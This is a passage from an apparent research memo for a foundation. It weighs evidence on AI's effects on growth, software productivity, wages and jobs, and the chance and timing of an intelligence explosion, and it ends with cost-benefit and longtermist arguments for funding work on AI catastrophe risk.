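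Jones and Tonetti use this framework to explain the past before they simulate the future. They estimate that if the United States had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least three percentage points a year faster. They used ChatGPT's research tool to measure how many tasks had moved, a step they call "heroic".

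In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, machines keep improving at the rate typical of US private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration. In another simulation, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This simulation starts from growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the real rate, so it describes an economy that has already broken with the past. Jones and Tonetti conclude that weak links slow down even a growth explosion.

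In the private-business simulation, the long-run result depends on how strongly new ideas and automation speed each other up. Jones and Tonetti sum up this feedback in one number, Φ (phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and below 1 it settles at Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ). Their estimate of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, though only after a very long transition. An estimate of 0.90 would imply 9 percent. No historical measurement of automation is accurate enough to show which value is right.

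Ordinary growth in the 2030s wouldn't give an official much evidence about whether a radical future lay further ahead, either. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3 percent of them. In the private-business case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years either way, then explodes if machines eventually do every task and dwindles if they don't.

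### From code to finished software

Programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records, so software is a good place to check whether gains on single tasks reach final output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that other countries were catching up.

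The cleanest evidence of a productivity gain comes from older tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each trial gave a random group of developers an assistant that suggested the next lines of code. Among 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

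*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. This supports Cunningham's criticism, since a forecast based on the first tools would have missed most of the rise.

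Much less reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. The gains shrank at each stage, most clearly for agents that work alongside the developer. IT Brew reports that these raised lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Developers chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so as they began a busy project, so part of the measured gain may not be due to AI.

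Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that elasticity, if coding accounted for half the cost of software and the human part stayed the same, 180 percent more coding would raise finished output by 24 percent, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 percent. This shows why another jump in coding ability might barely change the number of releases until AI also takes over testing, review and decisions about what to build. It isn't independent proof of weak links, because the estimate comes from the same developers.

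*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers 802 developers at a company that told its developers to double their output, and measures that output in pull requests. The evidence mostly suggests that developers didn't game the target by, for example, splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the mandate itself accounted for a rise in output of only about 9 percent. The rest of the rise came after each developer started using AI, and output doubled only after about nine months with the tool.

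Some of the increase came from longer hours. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The researchers had no record of reported faults, so they couldn't say whether the additional repairs fixed old mistakes or new ones made by AI. But they found that after AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature.

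Nine months is a long time to wait for the full effect of AI, and many firms have not started using it. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Slow uptake, slow learning and weak links could all explain why nine in ten executives had seen no effect at their own firms. But these explanations lead to different forecasts, because slow learning means that gains are still coming, while weak links mean that many may never arrive with the present tools.

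### Why wages could rise or collapse

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it look for other work, which pushes wages down. The product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the saving elsewhere, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. In the task models that Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed, wages can rise or fall, and new tasks for people help raise them.

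Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work and AI takes over nine of them. Employment in that trade then holds up only if sales rise tenfold. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Food became far cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much, and farm employment fell. Demand for software may respond more strongly. Imas said economists lack the data on buyers' responses needed to work out the outcome for each occupation.

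Weak links support wages only until machines can do every task that growth depends on. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo shows that wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power to do an hour of a person's work costs $3, an employer has little reason to pay that person more than $3 an hour. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Good wages in the 2030s would therefore be weak evidence about wages after full automation.

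People might still earn a good living where customers want a human to do the work. Imas calls this the relational sector, and he includes more than performing arts such as ballet. For example, a doctor could leave all the paperwork and calculations to AI while patients pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a human. In an experiment he helped run, people bid real money for an art print and offered much more when a human had made it. Their bids for the human-made print fell sharply when they learned there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect bids for the AI print. He takes this as a sign that buyers value a connection with the artist. The preference may not extend from art prints to accountancy, though, and Imas says the idea needs far more data.

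Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch, expects labour's share of income to fall. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia, who knows of horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, trying to forecast the effects of automation. The economist might reason that once machines made the first three plentiful, people would spend almost everything on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks this will probably happen again, although he says it could go either way.

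The two economists disagree about whether people will tire of machine-made goods faster than new ones appear. If they do, spending moves to human services, and labour's share of income can stay high even when everything else is automated. If new goods keep coming, that share can fall to almost nothing. Both economists accept this reasoning but differ on which outcome is more likely. No existing survey can settle the question, because the future goods don't exist yet.

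The spending habits of the rich also matter. Patel noted that very wealthy people spend a little on human services and leave most of their fortunes to build more machines. Trammell added that people who always want more capital will save more, so they may end up owning most of the wealth. Imas replied that great industrialists have usually turned to spending their money and giving it away. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die, and that a trust or a much longer life could remove that limit.

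The two economists largely agree in doubting a widely read scenario by the research firm Citrini, in which mass layoffs destroy demand and shrink the economy. Imas argues that for this to happen while technology improves, the owners of capital would have to neither spend nor invest their new income. That seems unlikely when AI is making investment more profitable.

### What has happened to employment

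Imas told Patel in June 2026 that the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the US labour market, could barely detect any effect of AI. He saw a possible effect among junior software developers, whose employment was still growing but had fallen slightly below trend. He dismissed stories of graduates unable to find programming jobs as anecdotes. He suspected that some firms were announcing layoffs to look up to date with AI.

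Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a clearer gap in August 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. These findings fit Imas's account of the whole economy. If one worker in fifty belonged to the affected group, a 19 percent shortfall would be less than 0.4 percent of all jobs, too little to stand out in national figures.

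Remote work could also explain why young workers have fared badly in jobs exposed to AI. These jobs can often be done from home, and a firm may avoid hiring beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. Researchers could test this by comparing exposed jobs done in offices with exposed jobs done at home. If young workers fared about as badly in both, that would point to AI, while a problem found only in remote jobs would point to the lack of training. The cause matters for policy because subsidised office apprenticeships would help with missing training but do little for workers whose tasks AI now does.

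### Who would gain, and what governments could do

Economists disagree even about how the split of income between labour and capital has changed in the past. Some say labour's share has fallen over the past few decades, while others, according to Imas, find no fall once they keep the accounting rules constant. Jones and Tonetti's simulations don't settle the future split either. Capital's share rises to 100 percent if machines eventually do everything, falls to zero if people permanently keep some essential tasks, and stays near 37 percent in the case between them.

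Molly Kinder, who writes about work and AI, describes a "messy middle" in which AI takes many jobs before it creates enough wealth to compensate the people who lose out. Trammell thinks this could happen only in a narrow range of cases. He argues that technology good enough to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast, and that high returns would turn small savings into comfortable incomes, though this would help only people who have savings. The range may also be wider than he thinks. In one variant of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GDP is only 7 percent above its path without AI, and protecting cognitive workers would take most of that gain.

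Imas worries more about gradual displacement of workers than about a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points. A government would treat the sudden rise as an emergency and might respond as quickly as it did in the pandemic. Telephone companies in the United States, by contrast, took from about 1920 to 1940 to automate their switchboards, although the technology already existed, and the operators found other work, mostly at lower pay. Unemployment figures would not show this slower harm, because the people affected would still have jobs.

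The proposed remedies work at different speeds. A negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, would protect people from the day it became law, but a later government could repeal it. Imas sees a similar danger in a universal basic income, because people without wages would depend on whoever held power for their basic needs. He prefers giving citizens shares. These would take years to pay off, and someone would have to choose them, which is difficult if the gains go to a few companies. Trammell suggests that the state use a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy shares for everyone. He estimates that, excluding the smallest US firms, private companies account for well under 20 percent of total firm value, so public markets would still cover most of the economy.

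These are useful distinctions, but a finance minister would also need a tax rate, a revenue estimate and a forecast of who would stop investing or leave. The interview gives none of these. They can't be worked out from the growth estimates, which differ tenfold and don't show how much of the gain would go to people whom a country can tax.

Nobody knows how quickly retraining could work at this scale, either. Trammell would put share ownership ahead of retraining, because AI could arrive too fast for people to learn new trades. He would not rely on shares alone, since slower progress would leave time for retraining to help. Respondents to Korinek and colleagues' survey expected a move to a new occupation to take eight months, but this is a guess, since most of them have not had to make such a move.

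There is even less evidence about poorer countries. Imas called middle-income and developing countries the profession's largest gap, and included himself in the criticism. Haskel's estimates differ threefold even between the United States and Europe, so applying an American figure to Nigeria would be little better than a guess. Cheap AI could let poorer countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking spread further there than in Germany. But if rich countries automate the production of goods they now import, poorer countries could lose those customers before gaining anything from AI. Trammell suggests that their governments buy shares in the AI supply chain now, through sovereign wealth funds or subsidies for citizens.

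Some of what we don't know would be inexpensive to find out. Imas complained that the main US database of the tasks in each job is poor and seldom updated, and that nobody systematically tracks which jobs appear and disappear. He proposed surveying people about what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each role. Our foundation could fund such work without first deciding whether Imas or Trammell is right.

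| Question | Known | Disputed | Barely studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | AI that affects few tasks by modest amounts adds little | 0.07 or 0.68 points a year from one formula; how easily tasks replace each other | Growth over the next decade if AI keeps improving |
| Productivity at work | Developers write far more code with AI, and releases rise much less | Whether review and testing will remain bottlenecks | The same chain from task to final product outside software |
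| Jobs and wages | No widespread US displacement by August 2026 | Whether AI or remote work explains the gap for young workers | What people will pay to have a human involved |
| Distribution | Growth alone does not determine labour's share | Past trend of that share; how likely a "messy middle" is | How displaced workers' pay changes after they find new jobs |
| Public finance | A negative income tax can start sooner than a share scheme can pay off | Whether to give people income or shares | Tax rates, revenue and effects on investment |
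| Retraining | Faster moves between occupations would raise output | Whether to put it before ownership of shares | Its speed when many people need it at once |
| Poorer countries | AI's gains need not be equal even among rich regions | Whether they would leap ahead or fall behind | Effects on their exports, jobs and tax revenue |

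## Estimating how likely moderate change is and how long it would last

A study of retraining or capital taxes takes years to finish, and officials need more years to act on it. Whether our foundation should pay for one therefore depends partly on how long the moderate path lasts. We need to estimate both the probability that change never becomes radical and, if it does, how many years that will take.

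Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that moderate change becomes radical. The chance of this not happening for a century is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6 percent, so moderate change will almost certainly end within that time, but on average it lasts about 20 years. A retraining study that took three years, and then produced one unit of benefit in each remaining year of moderate change, would produce about 16 units on average. If the yearly chance were 20 percent, it would produce about 2 units, and at 50 percent, an eighth of a unit. So someone who is certain that a radical future is coming can still have good reason to fund the study, provided that future is probably more than a few years away.

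### Dickens's case against a middle

Dickens relies on four premises to rule out any stable middle between a slowdown and a radically strange world:

- Only a natural barrier or a deliberate halt would keep AI from passing human level.
- AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, and would do far more than speed up research.
- Superintelligence would follow soon after AGI.
- Superintelligence would then transform technology, law and politics, probably within years.

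The premise about barriers allows for more moderate change than Dickens's conclusion suggests, because a slowdown could itself bring years of it. He gives no probability for a slowdown, but if a lasting one had a 40 percent chance, moderate change could account for much of that 40 percent. In the comments, Dickens agreed that AGI might not come soon and that planning for a world without it has value. He was mainly criticizing a narrower claim, made by some animal advocates, that AGI will solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells while regulators go on obstructing its sale. He is right that these advocates predict a revolution in technology and, without explaining why, a standstill in politics.

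The premise about replacing labour is true by definition once AGI exists, but AI might master some kinds of work many years before others. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much recent progress came from training AI on tasks whose results a computer can check, and that performance may level off on other tasks. A world with excellent AI programmers and mediocre AI managers would be the kind of moderate outcome Dickens rules out, and it could last as long as AI's abilities remained that uneven.

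Dickens borrows the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's image of AIs that think 100 times as fast as people, so that five centuries of history fit into five years. He infers that such AIs could develop molecular machines and self-copying space probes in about five years, though he grants that some kinds of progress can't be done in parallel. If a tenth of the time behind those inventions went into experiments that can't be sped up, such as following patients for years, then speeding up everything else 100-fold would shorten 500 years only to about 55. Dickens could answer that smarter researchers would need fewer experiments, but if he were wrong, institutions would have decades to adapt.

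A commenter called titotal similarly argued that someone in 1965 would have been confused by a future in which immensely powerful computers fit in a pocket but humans had travelled no further than the Moon. People can believe the future will be strange without knowing which of today's institutions it will overturn.

The premise that superintelligence soon follows AGI matters most for estimating how long the moderate path could last. Dickens calls the period between 2026 and AGI "probably short" but gives no number of years.

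### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. Better AI methods first have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Both steps take time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to stay in control, with a growing share of jobs devoted to supervising AI. Such a future would count as moderate or slight economic change.

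The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote Plan A, takes the opposite view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. As Dickens summarises it, AI progress has no strict speed limit, and there is no reason to expect it to stop short of superintelligence. The two sides are partly describing different workplaces. A hospital may need ten years to trust an AI diagnosis, but an AI company can use a new model to help develop its successor the day the model is ready. Slow adoption would therefore hold back the economy without necessarily slowing AI research. The economy could look normal until AI systems needed little human cooperation to have large effects.

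Chips, electricity and money also limit AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. How much such limits matter depends on how far researchers can get with the chips they already have.

### When AI research speeds itself up

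*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how software could drive an intelligence explosion. As AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Such a loop isn't enough to cause an explosion, since better computer chips have long helped engineers design the next ones without causing one. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so progress accelerates only if the growing workforce more than makes up for this.

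Economists express this with a formula. A is the level of AI technology, for example how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, and R is research effort:

Yearly increase in A = δ × A^φ × R^λ

δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi, unrelated to Jones and Tonetti's Φ) measures how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the yearly increase.

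Once AI does all the research, Ord explains, research effort is computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of R gives:

Yearly increase in A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Dividing by A turns this into a percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1) if computing power stays fixed. Growth therefore speeds up when λ + φ is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. The sum is above 1 exactly when the return to research, λ ÷ (1 − φ), is above 1.

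Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Return to research | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% longer | 7% shorter |
| Time for three doublings | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 13.9 years | 7.5 years |
| Later course | Keeps slowing | Infinite within 15 years, on paper |

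After three doublings, the two cases would be hard to tell apart, although progress eventually slows in one and keeps accelerating in the other. Both assume returns close to published estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists returns of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models.

No real technology would become infinite in this way. Ord points out that each cycle of the loop takes time, whether to train a model or to build a chip. Infinite growth would require this time to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle at a very fast steady rate and then level off near some ceiling.

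A minimum doubling time would not keep change moderate. If the first doubling in a loop took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, A would reach infinity after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, A would still be 512 times its starting level after five years.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, who had criticised growth forecasts for assuming that AI stops improving, led the most direct attempt to measure the loop. The team split its strength into three parts: the return to research effort, the amount by which better AI raises research effort, and the amount by which more efficient algorithms improve AI. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many tests.

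By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5).

The actual productivity gain per point looks lower than the threshold. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly an elevenfold gain. The reported gain is probably too high, so the loop may have been even weaker.

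However, an average over this period can hide a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

Their calculation holds computing power fixed. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, adds feedback loops through the wider economy. Better AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Using this framework, Cunningham and colleagues show that growth can accelerate when the loops' combined strength exceeds 1, even if the research loop's own strength is below 1. Their figures imply a strength of about 0.6 for the research loop, so the economic loops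 would have to add more than about 0.4. They have not estimated the strength of the economic loops, which they expect to work more slowly.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of improvement that the simple formula combines: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it does per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

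Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. In his model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people, so two doublings leave about 16 percent. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the 200,000 simulations in which he varied the uncertain inputs.

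Tadepalli warns that this 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence, and the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which would make an explosion less likely. The speed of efficiency progress affects the result most. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Measuring that speed better would help a funder more than refining any other input.

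The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps researchers enough to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually lead to an explosion if they continued. Even if AI research did accelerate, the moderate path might not end immediately. Cunningham and colleagues think the first gains could be limited to easily checked work, such as coding and mathematics, with slow progress elsewhere.

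### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the fullest survey of AI's economic effects, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned economists, AI experts from companies and think tanks, "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public.

Respondents estimated the probability that each of three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid, would best match AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it, so the survey's "moderate" scenario is not the same as the moderate path. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents also forecast average yearly growth in US output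 over five-year periods and the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 69 | 52 | 38 | 401 |
| Average chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 (median) | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
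| 80 percent range, if progress is rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Participation in 2050 (median; about 62% in 2026) | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. Their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent, about half a point above most official and private forecasts. On growth alone, that would count as slight change. Even if progress is rapid, every group's median growth forecast is below the 10 percent that would count as radical.

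The survey had no questions about the labour share or control over AI, so a radical future could be more likely than the growth forecasts suggest. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario and found about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. The labour share could easily fall below 50 percent in such an economy.

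The economists expected modest growth for reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants.

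These reasons are convincing for AI that assists people, but less so for the rapid scenario, where AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. AI of this kind could plan much of its own adoption, while factory owners had to work out how to use electric motors themselves. For growth to be only 3.5 percent two decades later, regulation, physical construction or the few remaining human tasks would have to hold the economy back for most of that time.

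The experts also disagree most about this. In their survey, Karger and colleagues found that disagreements about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If the survey is right, much of the disagreement would remain even with better forecasts of AI's abilities.

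Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest in ways that the researchers' adjustments for experience and region can't correct for. The answers may also be out of date. The survey opened in the same month that, according to METR, Anthropic's models began improving faster, so respondents had seen little of that faster progress.

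### Why the dates differ by decades

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ partly because they are about different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap. Rewording the same question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, which suggests that many respondents hold no firm view.

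Estimates also depend on the forecasting method. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power give central dates in the 2030s. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and superforecasters 8 percent, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. These estimates could all be right, because AI might build its successor without speeding up progress much. But Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training often disagree even when they look at the same data.

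Past forecasts have erred in both directions. In the 1965 paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. More recently, AI researchers seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, and their date for full automation became 48 years earlier. Such large shifts in one year show that neither date is very reliable. There is also no record of resolved AGI forecasts to show which forecasting method works best.

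### A range for both quantities

The chance of a radical future by 2050 is roughly the chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all human work by then, multiplied by the chance that radical change then follows in time. This estimate is slightly low because it leaves out radical change caused by weaker AI.

The researchers' median forecast of 2047 suggests about a 50 percent chance that such AI will arrive by about then. A reader who trusts the forecasts for the 2030s might say 90 percent. The economists' forecasts suggest something like a 20 percent chance that radical change would follow, after allowing for a collapse in the labour share or a loss of control. Karger and colleagues cite a review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Dickens's argument would justify 90 percent or more.

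| | Slow view | Middle view | Fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all human work by 2050 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Radical change follows by 2050 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Radical change by 2050 | 10% | 25% | 81% |
| No radical change by 2050 | 90% | 75% | 19% |
| No radical change by 2100 | 72% | 41% | Under 1% |
| Expected years without radical change, out of the next ten | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

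The last two rows assume the same risk every year. On the fast view, the risk might instead come early. If the whole 81 percent fell between the start of 2029 and the end of 2032, the foundation could still expect about five of the next ten years to pass without radical change.

Defensible estimates of the chance of avoiding radical change therefore range from about 20 to 90 percent up to 2050, and from almost zero to about 70 percent up to 2100. The range for the next decade is much narrower, at roughly five to ten expected years without radical change. These estimates rest on judgement, and someone who combined the fast view's timing with near certainty about what follows would expect fewer than five years.

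Some of those years may bring only slight change, and the economic programme would do less good in them. If half of them did, the foundation could expect two and a half to five years of moderate change in the coming decade. A three-year study that began now could still be useful if there were five such years, but if there were only two and a half, most of them might pass before it was finished. In that case, the economic programme would have to favour work that produces usable results within a year or two.

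Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that should make planners doubt the longer timelines, including AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that does more than half of all AI research. If either appears, the foundation should move towards the fast view.

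## Weighing what is at stake

Even if the foundation expects five more years of moderate change, the stakes could justify spending most of its money preparing for radical futures. Some defenders of this view count only people alive today, all of whom could die in a catastrophe. Others also count everyone who might be born later, which makes the numbers vastly larger but requires more assumptions.

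### Counting only people alive today

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

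In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this price to the risk that AI kills everyone. According to Gilson (2026), Jones has two scenarios in mind. Someone could use AI to make a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe people out, perhaps without malice. As a rough comparison, Jones uses Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back their activity in response.

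In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Safety spending has diminishing returns:

Remaining risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × e^(−k × spending)

The constant k measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 percent, half of it is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

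| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count, but only as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with settings drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

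The results look too high given the value the model places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output, or $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth only about $33,000 a person. The gap seems to arise because the model in the March 2025 version of the paper counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's spending from people's consumption. If the model subtracted all ten years of spending, the first dollar in the baseline would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

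The case holds if the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety. But individual estimates range from zero to almost 100 percent among the experts listed in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

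How much each dollar reduces the risk matters just as much, but Jones has no record of past safety spending from which to estimate it. In a US economy of about $29 trillion, his baseline implies that the foundation's $20 million would lower the risk by about 2 in a billion. That would save about 19 lives in expectation among the world's 8 billion people, at roughly $1 million each. US agencies would accept that price, but the best health charities save a life for about $4,000.

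The $20 million would have to lower the risk by about 0.6 in a million to match those charities, counting only present lives. That is about 260 times as much as in Jones's baseline. This isn't absurd, because his curve describes spending on the scale of a whole economy, and the first few million dollars could pay for much better opportunities than the last trillion.

Governments may prefer this version of the argument because it relies on methods they already use. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes. They think arguments based on the far future are unsuitable for a democratic government, since they would justify reducing the risk of catastrophe even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

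### Counting everyone who might live later

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of other star systems. Our local supercluster has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while an existential catastrophe, which kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, loses nearly all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

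Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, developed this into the claim that effects on the very long run are the most important feature of many present choices. In its simplest form, their argument has four premises:

- The expected number of future people is enormous.
- A person's welfare matters equally whenever they live.
- We can predictably change whether those people exist or how well they live.
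- The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 percent chance that civilisation lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people in each century, which gives 10^15 expected people. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) uses a 0.1 percent chance and gets 10^14. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) calls 10^16 a typical lower-end estimate. According to Thornley's *Summary*, a later version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper uses 10^24 because people might settle space or create digital minds.

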